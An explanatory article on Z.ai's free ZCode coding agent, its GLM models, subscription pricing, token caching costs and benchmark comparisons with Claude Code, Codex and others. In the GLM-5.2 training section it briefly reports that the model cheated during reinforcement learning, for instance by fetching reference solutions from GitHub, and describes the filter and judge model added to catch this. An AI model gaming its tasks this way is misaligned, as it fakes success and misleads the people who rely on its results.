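# ZCode: Z.ai's free coding agent and its competition with Claude Code, Codex and other tools

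## Coding agents, the models inside them, and Z.ai

On 1 July 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai launched ZCode worldwide. ZCode is a free coding agent for desktop computers, software in which a language model reads a project, edits its files, runs commands and checks the results with little supervision. Z.ai earns its money from the GLM models that ZCode uses, mainly through a monthly subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, according to Techzine's *Z.ai takes on Cursor and Claude Code with free ZCode*. The free app is meant to bring developers to the paid models. Z.ai added free usage and larger quotas for the launch, as Shen (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*.

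Choosing a coding agent means choosing a model, a harness and a way of paying, even if one company sells all three together. The model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, context and permissions and runs it in a loop. The American company Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Likewise, ZCode is the harness and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released the month before, is the model.

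### One bug fix, request by request

Suppose a bug in an online shop's code charges a customer with a 10 percent voucher $81 for a $100 order instead of $90, and one of the project's automatic tests fails. The developer opens a coding agent and types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses almost the same request as an example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the internal workings of OpenAI's agent, Codex. Claude Code and Codex work in much the same way.

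The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools available to the model, a note on the folder it is working in and what it may change there, and finally the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

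The model has not yet seen any code, so its first answer is a tool call rather than a fix. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. This one gives the command that runs the tests. The harness runs that command on the developer's machine, appends the output ("expected 90, got 81") to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The second answer calls for a search for the discount function, and the third for the file that contains it. The fourth is an edit that deletes a duplicated line. Depending on the permissions the developer has set, the harness either makes the edit or asks for approval first. The fifth answer calls for the tests again. The tests pass, and the sixth answer is only a message that the discount now applies once. Because it contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and returns control to the developer.

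Deleting one line took six requests, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

The division of labour also affects privacy, because the model receives only what the harness sends, while the harness can usually access every file in the project folder. A developer who installs a harness is therefore trusting its maker with more than the few files a given fix requires.

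### Why the token counts run into the millions

A language model retains nothing between requests. The harness therefore has to resend the entire conversation each time, including every file and test result so far, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains.

In an invented but realistic example, the opening prompt is 20,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000. The six requests of the discount fix then carry 20,000 tokens, 22,000, and so on up to 30,000, for a total of 150,000, although the conversation contains only 30,000 tokens of distinct text. If the session continues to fifty requests, the total is 3.45 million tokens, for 118,000 tokens of distinct text. In general, with an opening prompt of *B* tokens and *a* tokens added per step, *n* requests carry *nB* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of requests, so long sessions use far more tokens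 than their length would suggest.

Model companies avoid most of the repeated computation by caching. Since the harness adds new text only at the end, each request starts with an exact copy of the previous one, and the servers can reuse their earlier work on that part. The reused tokens are called cached input and cost less than fresh input. In the fifty-request session, 3.33 million of the 3.45 million tokens would be cached. The match has to be exact from the first token onward. Each model also has its own cache, so a developer who switches models during a session pays the full input price for the entire history on the next request.

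Real sessions look much like the invented one. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code in the summer of 2026. The work used 992.5 million tokens, of which 94.8 percent were cache reads and 0.4 percent were output, so the model re-read about 260 tokens for every one it wrote. One engineer is a small sample, but measurements from quite different settings are similar. In the Codex sessions used for experiments in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), which averaged 13 turns, 94.1 percent of input tokens came from the cache. The baseline agent in *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) used an average of 2.69 million tokens per task, of which 2.60 million were cached input.

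This growth is limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, which for GLM-5.2 is one million tokens. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a summary, and instructions from early in the session can get lost. A large window delays compaction, but it also lets the amount of text the model re-reads with each request keep growing. In the sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the model re-read an average of 70,000 tokens per request in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. Even requests to explain something, most of which involved no tool call, used a median of 182,000 tokens, because the model had to process everything that came before.

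### Paying by the token or by the month

In May 2026 Z.ai's price list, *Pricing*, charged developers who pay per token for GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, $1.40 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. At those rates the average task of 2.69 million tokens would cost about 92 cents, including 68 cents for cached input. Without the cache discount it would cost about $3.90. Cached tokens have the lowest rate but make up most of the bill because there are so many of them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of a bug fix, from setup to final checks.

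So the choice of harness can change what a model costs. Some developers route Claude Code's requests through an intermediary server, and Anthropic warns that if the server strips out the markers that request caching, the whole conversation counts as uncached input on every turn. The cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real bug reports in the same harness, and two of them, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but it shows that a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per bug fixed.

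The developer also can't know in advance how much a fix will cost. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same bug four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and tended to underestimate it.

A subscription moves this uncertainty from the developer to the seller. The developer pays a fixed monthly fee and may use the models up to some limit. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees work for chatbots because a typical user consumes a predictable and bounded number of tokens, an assumption that doesn't hold for agents. This is presumably why sellers of coding subscriptions set limits. The GLM Coding Plan has three tiers, Lite, Pro and Max. Amplifying recorded that by November 2026 each tier had its own weekly allowance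 of credits, the plan's unit of usage. A subscriber who has used up an allowance can wait for the next one or, with some sellers, pay extra to continue.

Techzine gave the plan's lowest price at launch as $16.20 a month, which would buy about 17 or 18 average tasks at the per-token rates above. The subscription would be cheaper for a developer who uses an agent every day, provided the allowance covers that much use, while paying per token would be cheaper for someone who opens the app twice a month. Subscribers also risk getting less usage for their fee, since the seller sets the allowance and can change it.

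ZCode also lets developers run another provider's model by entering a key, a password-like code that identifies them as that provider's customer. They pay the provider directly, and Z.ai earns nothing from the work. This option is usually called "bring your own key", or BYOK.

### The five rivals

Five products are often named as ZCode's competitors. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, which developers can use in a terminal (a text-only command window), a code editor, a desktop app or a browser. Codex is OpenAI's agent and comes in several forms, including a terminal program, a cloud service and an extension for the VS Code editor. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, works mainly as an assistant inside existing code editors. It had the most users of any such tool in July 2026, about 20 million by Techzine's count. Google Antigravity is a development application for directing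 agents. Cursor, owned by SpaceX, is a code editor with its own agent.

Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, a deal that Techzine had put at $60 billion. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product was now called Grok Build. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, already had a terminal agent of that name, which it had presented in *Introducing Grok Build*. The editor and the terminal tool now share a brand and Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Below, "Cursor" always means the editor, and "xAI's Grok Build" means the terminal tool.

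Cursor's experience also shows the risk for a harness that depends on other companies' models. After the sale, OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. It later extended the deadline without naming a new date, so Cursor's users still have those models for now.

### Z.ai and its open models

Z.ai controls both the coding agent and the model inside it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The company grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is known as Zhipu or Zhipu AI in China and as Z.ai abroad, and its shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the world's first listed company to focus on foundation models for artificial general intelligence, but the city is promoting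 a local firm, and the claim depends heavily on how one defines the category.

Unlike Anthropic's models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is open-weight. Anyone may download its trained parameters, run them and build commercial products on them under the MIT License, one of the most permissive software licences. Few individuals can run it, because a model with 744 billion parameters is far too large for an ordinary computer, but other companies can and sell access to it. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, runs the later GLM-5.3 on its own servers and charges the same three rates that Z.ai had listed for GLM-5.1.

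Shen writes that Z.ai presented itself as a champion of open-weight models at a time when many developers were frustrated with Anthropic. Open weights attract users to a model, but those users don't necessarily become customers of the company that trained it. A developer who likes GLM-5.2 can rent it from another provider and run it in someone else's harness, and Z.ai earns nothing. A subscription that is cheaper than paying per token gives that developer a reason to buy from Z.ai, and a free harness tuned to Z.ai's own model might do the same.

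## September 2025 to May 2026: GLM models inside other companies' tools

Before Z.ai had its own coding agent, it sold its models to users of rival agents, the most important of which was Claude Code. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own Claude models, but developers can switch it to GLM by entering Z.ai's server address and a Z.ai key in the settings. Z.ai then receives the requests and charges them to the developer's Z.ai account.

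### Changing the address and the key

The switch works because Z.ai runs an Anthropic-compatible endpoint, a server address that accepts requests and returns replies in Anthropic's format. Claude Code still runs the loop on the developer's machine, but its requests go to Z.ai, and GLM writes the tool calls. Z.ai collects the fee and receives whatever parts of the project Claude Code sends, while Anthropic earns nothing from the tokens.

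Claude Code requests models by Anthropic's names, so Z.ai matches each name to a GLM model. At the end of 2025, requests for Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's larger models, went to GLM-4.7 by default, while requests for the small, fast Haiku went to GLM-4.5-Air, which handled minor jobs such as searching files. Z.ai could change these defaults for everyone. When it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, it switched existing subscribers to the new model automatically, unless they had specified an older version in their settings.

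Longform.social's *Using z.ai with Claude Code for Cheaper* pointed out that GLM-4.6, the model of autumn 2025, could not process images. It needed a separate add-on for that, which Z.ai included only in the more expensive subscriptions.

Z.ai also runs an endpoint in OpenAI's format, so its models can be used in many other harnesses. Its *Quick Start* guide lists Cursor, Cline, Roo Code, Kilo Code, OpenCode, Goose and several more. Subscribers may use the GLM Coding Plan only in tools that Z.ai supports. This rule benefits Z.ai, which charges a flat monthly fee and would lose money on anyone who used a coding subscription to run, for example, a busy customer-service bot.

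### Anthropic shuts out Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic ended that access with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The new rule excluded any organisation, wherever it operated, that was more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

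The next day, Z.ai posted an offer on the Chinese messaging service WeChat to help Claude users move to GLM-4.5, telling them that they only had to replace the server address, according to TelecomLive's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). The offer was aimed at anyone whose software called Claude, including companies that had built Claude into their own products. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that the offer came with a package for developers at a fraction of Claude's price. Anthropic put its own loss from the restriction in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

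One company affected was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its Singapore-based code editor, Trae, immediately removed Claude, Chang and Hsiao reported in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. ByteDance had its own editor and users, but it still lost a leading model because Anthropic changed its terms. The episode was free advertising for Z.ai, since GLM was one of the few replacements that required almost no new programming. It is unknown how many of the excluded companies moved to GLM, and price was another obvious cause of the later growth in Z.ai's subscriptions.

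### The GLM Coding Plan at $3 a month

Z.ai introduced the GLM Coding Plan in 2025, when GLM-4.5 was its main model, and advertised it to Claude Code users. In the press release *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan, Making Top-Tier AI Development Accessible to All*, the company promised that the top tier, Max, would allow three times as much use as Anthropic's largest Claude Max subscription. Max also allowed four times as much use as the middle tier, Pro, for twice the price.

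The cheapest tier, Lite, started at about $3 a month, Xu reported in *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*. This was an introductory price; the longform.social post lists the regular fees in the GLM-4.6 period as $6 for Lite, $30 for Pro and $60 for Max, compared with roughly $100 or $200 for Claude Max. Developers spread the word by sharing links in chat groups, according to remio's *The GLM Coding Plan Went Viral in North America*.

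By early December 2025 the business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, co-founder Zhang Peng said in Bloomberg's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China's First AI IPO* (2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave the same revenue figure and counted 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries. That works out to a little under $8 per developer per month, so most subscribers were probably on Lite or still paying an introductory price.

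Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and its chairman, Liu Debing, presented low prices as the company's way to compete abroad. Liu told Bloomberg TV that Z.ai charged one-seventh of what its rivals charged and predicted that American companies would have to join the price competition that Chinese firms already faced. Within five weeks, Z.ai had limited its sales and raised its prices.

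### Too many customers for the chips

Z.ai first limited sales, releasing a fixed number of new subscriptions each morning at ten from 23 January. Longport, a financial news service, reported that the company gave no end date. The quota was 20 percent of the previous level of sign-ups, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. Z.ai said the surge in users had caused slow responses and errors at peak hours, and that it wanted to reserve its computing power for existing customers, whose subscriptions continued to renew. It also announced a crackdown on "malicious" use. Z.ai did not open the restricted plan for general purchase until 31 July, after a further price rise, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API user base nears 7 million* (2026).

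On 12 February Z.ai raised the price of new subscriptions by at least 30 percent with immediate effect. Existing subscribers were exempt, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. Z.ai also abolished the discount on first purchases, so new customers faced a far larger increase. TechRounder's *Is the GLM Coding Plan Lite still available* lists Lite after the February change at $30 a quarter, or $10 a month, more than three times the old introductory price.

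Z.ai told its users that demand was growing quickly and that it was investing more to keep up. It gave shareholders a more flattering explanation in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its stock-exchange name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. It credited its "technological leadership" and wrote that the market was moving from a price war to a recognition of value. But the same announcement describes a shortage of computing power since February, which is the simpler explanation, because a company that is already turning buyers away can raise its prices without losing sales.

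The price of Lite then rose again. TechRounder later found it at $48.60 a quarter, or $16.20 a month, the figure Techzine reported in July. The increase probably came before 21 April, when Z.ai acknowledged "a recent price increase" in a notice to subscribers. Lite now cost about as much as GitHub Copilot and Claude Pro, which remio puts at $10 to $20 a month, so any remaining saving had to come from a larger usage allowance.

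In the April notice, Z.ai also cancelled the automatic renewal of early customers' subscriptions from 30 April, eleven weeks after it had exempted those customers from the February increase. Their old subscriptions had no weekly limit on use, while the current ones did. As compensation, they received two free months of the equivalent new plan and could then buy it at half price for a limited time.

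Developers who paid by the token faced increases too. On 8 April Z.ai raised prices with GLM-5.1 by 8 to 17 percent, according to AlgeriaTech, which saw the increase as the end of a price war that Chinese AI companies had fought for most of 2025. The price gap with Anthropic narrowed over the spring. In February GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million tokens of input and $3.20 for output, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. By May GLM-5.1 cost $1.40 and $4.40, so the Claude model was about four times as expensive for input instead of five, and about six times as expensive for output instead of eight.

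The number of paying developers still grew. Z.ai reported more than 242,000 in its annual results, and Dolphin Research, which publishes notes for investors, dated the figure to March 2026. That was 61 percent more than CGTN's count from late 2025. Everyone who had subscribed before 12 February was still paying the old prices, so the growth doesn't show that developers accepted the new ones.

Revenue is better evidence. Z.ai's cloud business, which includes subscriptions and sales by the token, took in 190 million yuan in 2025 and 825 million ($123 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The cloud business grew from 26 to 87 percent of the company's revenue, and coding became the main source of income. After the direct costs of providing the service, Z.ai kept about 19 percent of cloud revenue in 2025 and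 25 percent in the first half of 2026. These margins are thin for a software business, even before research costs. The company as a whole lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months, more than twice its revenue.

### What the new models could do

Higher prices were easier to defend because the models were improving. Google Cloud's *GLM 4.7* describes GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, as a model for coding, tool use and complex reasoning. Google sold access to it from 6 January 2026, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. In a harness such as Claude Code, tool use matters as much as code quality, because a malformed tool call can stall the agent even when the model has found the bug.

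GLM-5 followed in February 2026. Z.ai had first tested it under the name Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, so users judged it without knowing who had made it. Z.ai described GLM-5 as a move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and the model writes it, to "agentic engineering", in which the model also plans, tests and corrects its work over a long task.

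Z.ai trained GLM-5 for such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a test checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. One attempt at a programming task may take minutes and another hours, so chips would stand idle if every update waited for the slowest attempt. Z.ai's training software, Slime, therefore lets some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model. As a result, many attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Z.ai corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each attempt by how much more or less likely the current version would be to produce it. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, the model learned this way from more than 10,000 real software engineering environments.

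The second change was sparse attention. In an ordinary language model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, which becomes expensive in a session of several hundred thousand tokens. GLM-5 instead selects only some of the earlier tokens for each new one. Z.ai reported that this halved the cost of running the model with no loss of performance. Because Z.ai was short of chips, such a saving would also let it serve more customers.

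GLM-5.1, the model on sale in April and May, was meant to stay productive over longer sessions, in which it runs experiments, reads the results and revises its approach. *GLM 5.1*, a page from Doubleword, which hosts the model, reports a wide lead over GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and on NL2Repo, which asks for a whole project from a written description. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 percent, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 57.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Z.ai API Developer Guide 2026*, a guide on a developer's blog. Differences that small are weak evidence of which model is better, and newer models have since overtaken all three. But in the spring of 2026, a developer who used GLM inside Claude Code to save money was no longer clearly settling for a much weaker model.

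### The first Z Code

In December 2025 Z.ai also released its own program for developers, then spelled Z Code, a light code editor that ran other companies' agents. Developers could set what an agent was allowed to do and edit the history of a conversation. If an agent had misunderstood an earlier request, the developer could correct the request itself so that later prompts no longer included the misunderstanding. The developer would lose the cache discount on everything after the edited passage.

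Z Code gave Z.ai its own interface for developers, but third-party agents ran the agent loop inside it until June 2026, when Z.ai replaced them with its own agent.

### A supplier inside someone else's tool

Z.ai doesn't control the defaults in other companies' tools. Claude Code uses Claude by default, so anyone who wanted GLM had to find out about it, buy a key and change the settings. Those users could switch to another cheap provider, or back to Anthropic, just as quickly. Anthropic could also change Claude Code in ways that help Claude but cause problems for GLM, and Z.ai would have to adapt. Removing the address setting altogether would be harder, because paying Anthropic customers who route their requests through an intermediary server also need it.

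Z.ai's dependence on other companies' tools was expensive because GLM Coding Plan subscribers paid a flat fee. The harness largely determined how much computing a task took, and Z.ai bore that cost at a time when it had too few chips. It rationed subscribers' usage but could not make the harness more efficient. In its interim results, Z.ai later listed context management and caching among the jobs that ZCode does for its models.

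Z.ai kept part of the customer relationship, since it knew who its subscribers were, billed them and received their requests. But the subscribers worked in a program with Anthropic's name on it, and Anthropic decided which new features it got.

Still, the arrangement had served Z.ai well. An endpoint costs far less to build than an editor, and it reached people who already knew how to use an agent and were used to paying for one. The 150,000 paying developers reported by CGTN had signed up by late 2025, when Z Code was brand new or did not yet exist. Other companies' products could also spread a new model faster than Z.ai could alone. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all added GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. In March 2026 Z.ai started a separate subscription for OpenClaw, an agent program made outside the company, and sold 400,000 subscriptions in 20 days, well above the Coding Plan's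 total at the time.

A popular harness of its own would not have solved Z.ai's most pressing problem that spring either, which was a shortage of chips. The company could not serve everyone who wanted a coding subscription, so it sold new ones under a daily quota.

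## June 2026: GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's own agent

On 13 June 2026 Z.ai gave subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The same day it replaced the other companies' agents in its desktop program with its own. Three days later it released the model's weights under the MIT License, as Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Per-token prices were the same as for GLM-5.1. Z.ai was still rationing new subscriptions, so it needed a model that was cheap to run almost as much as it needed a better one.

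### Inside GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The model has 78 layers. According to Vultr, a cloud company that hosts it, a router inside these layers picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used, so GLM-5.2 needs about 80 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.5 trillion if it used all its parameters.

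The design saves computation but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, and the full weights take up 1.51 terabytes. When a company serves thousands of developers from the same machines, they share the cost of that memory, so the saving in computation matters more.

The context window grew from 200,000 tokens to one million. The sparse attention that Z.ai had introduced with GLM-5 did not reduce computation enough to make that practical. For every new token, a component called the indexer scores all the earlier tokens and picks the ones to attend to. Each score takes little computation, but a full context requires about a million of them in every layer that runs the indexer. In GLM-5.2 the indexer runs in only one layer out of four, and the other three reuse its selection. Z.ai calls this IndexShare and reports in the model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*,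 that it cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of a million tokens. If nothing else changed, the indexers must previously have accounted for about 87 percent of the computation at that length.

Other hosts did not necessarily offer the full context window. Cloudflare started with 262,144 tokens and planned to raise the limit later, according to its *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026).

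Z.ai also made the model generate text faster. A small draft component predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. GLM-5.2 accepts an average of 5.47 tokens at a time, up from 4.56 in GLM-5.1, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The draft component probably explains why the model card lists 753 billion parameters instead of 744 billion.

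Developers can choose between two effort levels, High and Max, which control how much the model reasons in text before it answers, or switch reasoning off. Max is the default. In its README, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai tells developers to keep that setting when they reproduce benchmark results, so the published scores mostly show the model at its slowest and most expensive.

Z.ai changed its training method for GLM-5.2 because the tasks had become so long. Its earlier models tried each task several times, and training rewarded the attempts that beat the average. Z.ai cut GLM-5.2's long attempts into pieces, which made such averages awkward to use, so it switched to a method in which a second model, the critic, judges each attempt separately. GLM-5.2 also cheated more often than GLM-5.1 had, for instance by fetching the reference solution from GitHub instead of solving the problem. Z.ai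 added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and another language model to judge them. When a call turned out to be a shortcut, the system gave GLM-5.2 dummy data and continued the training.

GLM-5.2 accepts only text as input, so a developer who wants an agent to look at a screenshot of a broken web page needs another model for that step.

### The Huawei claim

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that Z.ai had "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips alone. According to the article, Z.ai said it used roughly 100,000 Ascend 910B processors for the GLM-5 family and no Nvidia chips at any stage. The United States put Z.ai on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025, which cut the company off from Nvidia's best products. The claim is politically charged because, if true, it means American export controls failed to stop Z.ai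 from training the kind of model they were meant to prevent.

Z.ai's own documents don't support that claim. The company names no training hardware in the README or the model card. The model card, which FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2* reproduces, mentions Ascend chips only as hardware on which customers can run the finished model, which is far easier than training it.

The claim of all-Huawei training seems to have started with GLM-5 in February. Hugging Face published an article that attributed the claim to Reuters, but Reuters had written that Z.ai developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". Inference means running a model, so the wording could mean that Z.ai used the chips to train GLM-5 or only to run it. Z.ai had announced in January that it trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, so it evidently likes to publicise such training when it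 can. The GLM-5.2 documents don't mention it, which counts slightly against the claim, though it may still be true. Nobody has shown that it is.

### Test scores, Z.ai's and other people's

Z.ai's headline result for GLM-5.2 was 81.0 percent on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1. GLM-5.1 had scored 63.5 (62.0 in the README), and the strongest rivals in Z.ai's table, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 85.0 and 84.0. Z.ai gave the model four hours per task and up to 500 rounds in the neutral harness Terminus-2. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself and got 78 percent (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). A three-point gap is normal between two test set-ups, and the outside result confirms most of the improvement over GLM-5.1.

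Z.ai reported a score of 62.1 percent on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well behind Opus 4.8's 69.2. Z.ai also ran this test itself, with what it describes as "a tailored instruction prompt".

GLM-5.2 compares less favorably on DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, the company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, so no model can have seen the solutions in its training data. Every model attempts each task four times in the same simple harness, without internet access, and a program checks whether the resulting software works correctly. The score is the share of all attempts that pass. GLM-5.2 scored 44 percent, give or take two points, on the 20 June leaderboard, which theanonymousone (2026) shared on the forum Hacker News in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*.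 Z.ai's own run had produced 46.2 percent.

GPT-5.5 trailed GLM-5.2 by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro but led it by 23 on DeepSWE. This may be partly because the models had seen some of the solutions before, but DeepSWE's instructions are also about half as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and its solutions need 5.5 times as much code. DeepSWE is probably the better guide for a developer who has a private codebase and writes short requests. GLM-5.2 still did much better on it than GLM-5.1, which scored 18 percent in Z.ai's run.

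Outside companies ran some of the longest tests in Z.ai's table. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.8 on Proximal's FrontierSWE, but Opus scored twice as high as GLM-5.2 on Abundant AI's SWE-Marathon. On PostTrainBench, in which an agent tries to improve small language models by training them, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 percent. Z.ai's table lists Opus 4.8 at 37.2 percent, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports 34.1, which would put GLM-5.2 slightly ahead.

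| Test | Figures from | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Z.ai | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Z.ai | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE | Z.ai | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |
| DeepSWE | Public leaderboard | 44 | – | 59 | 67 |
| FrontierSWE | Proximal, via Z.ai | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI, via Z.ai | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

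Artificial Analysis also combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the June version, 11 points more than GLM-5.1 and seven more than the next open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.

The account above describes June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* uses a later, harder version of the index, on which GLM-5.2 scores 39 and Opus 5 scores 51. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 scores 4.6 percent and its August successor, GLM-5.3, scores 28.3 percent, according to Z.ai's own figures, which SemiAnalysis collected.

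### "Nearly tied after three attempts"

The most widely repeated comparison came from a customer, the American data company Snowflake, which gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 103 programming tasks, three times each. The code had to work on both Snowflake's own database system and DuckDB. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2026) summed up the result as "nearly tied after three attempts", which is accurate but easy to misread.

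A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts worked. By that measure, GLM-5.2 solved 66 percent and Opus 67 percent, a difference of one task. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 47.6 percent of single attempts and Opus on 53.7 percent, according to The Decoder's *Snowflake CEO finds GLM-5.2 competitive with Opus 4.7*. These rates are presumably averages over each model's 309 runs, with 147 successes for GLM-5.2 and 166 for Opus, because no whole number of successes out of 103 tasks gives 53.7 percent.

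The two models could therefore solve about the same number of tasks, but GLM-5.2 was less reliable. On tasks that it solved at least once, it succeeded in about 72 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Opus. Whether this matters depends on how a developer detects a failed attempt. With good automatic tests, the developer loses a few minutes and runs the task again. Without them, someone has to read all three versions and work out which is right, so the single-attempt figure is the relevant one. The six-point gap is also small for 103 tasks, and some of it may be luck.

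Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that GLM-5.2 was good at checking its code on both databases, and that this let it solve some tasks no other model solved. But it stopped too early on some tasks and checked the wrong things on others. On one task it spent 24 minutes and 411 tool calls on checks such as counting rows, and none of its three attempts succeeded. Opus solved the same task in nine minutes with 49 calls.

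### How much cheaper it was

GLM-5.2 cost 72 percent less per input token and 82 percent less per output token than Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The saving can be much smaller in agent work, because GLM-5.2 tends to use more tokens and most of them are cached input. The price gap is narrowest there, with GLM-5.2 at $0.26 per million tokens and Opus at $0.50.

In Snowflake's test, GLM-5.2 used 860 million tokens and Opus 439 million. Snowflake's breakdown by type of token isn't public. If the mix resembled that of the engineer whose Claude Code sessions Vartziotis and colleagues analysed, about 95 percent was cached input and 0.4 percent was output. At list prices, GLM-5.2 would then have cost about $285 and Opus about $357. That is a saving of about a fifth, much less than the "fraction of the cost" in the headlines suggests.

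The savings were larger on DeepSWE, whose leaderboard records actual costs. GLM-5.2 averaged $3.92 per task, GPT-5.5 $7.23, Opus 4.8 $13.22 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, $21.63. Failed attempts also cost money, so a fairer measure is the cost per solved task, found by dividing these averages by the success rates. That comes to about $8.90 for GLM-5.2, $10.80 for GPT-5.5, $22.40 for Opus 4.8 and $30.90 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was therefore far cheaper than the Claude models but only about $2 cheaper per solved task than GPT-5.5, which solved about 50% more tasks. Few developers would accept the extra failures for that saving.

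Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per task of any model at its level, about 46 cents. GLM-5.1 had cost 25 cents at the same token prices. GLM-5.2 cost more because it produced 43,000 output tokens per task, most of them reasoning, up from 26,000. Z.ai's subscribers pay a flat fee, so the extra text takes up scarce chip capacity without bringing in more revenue.

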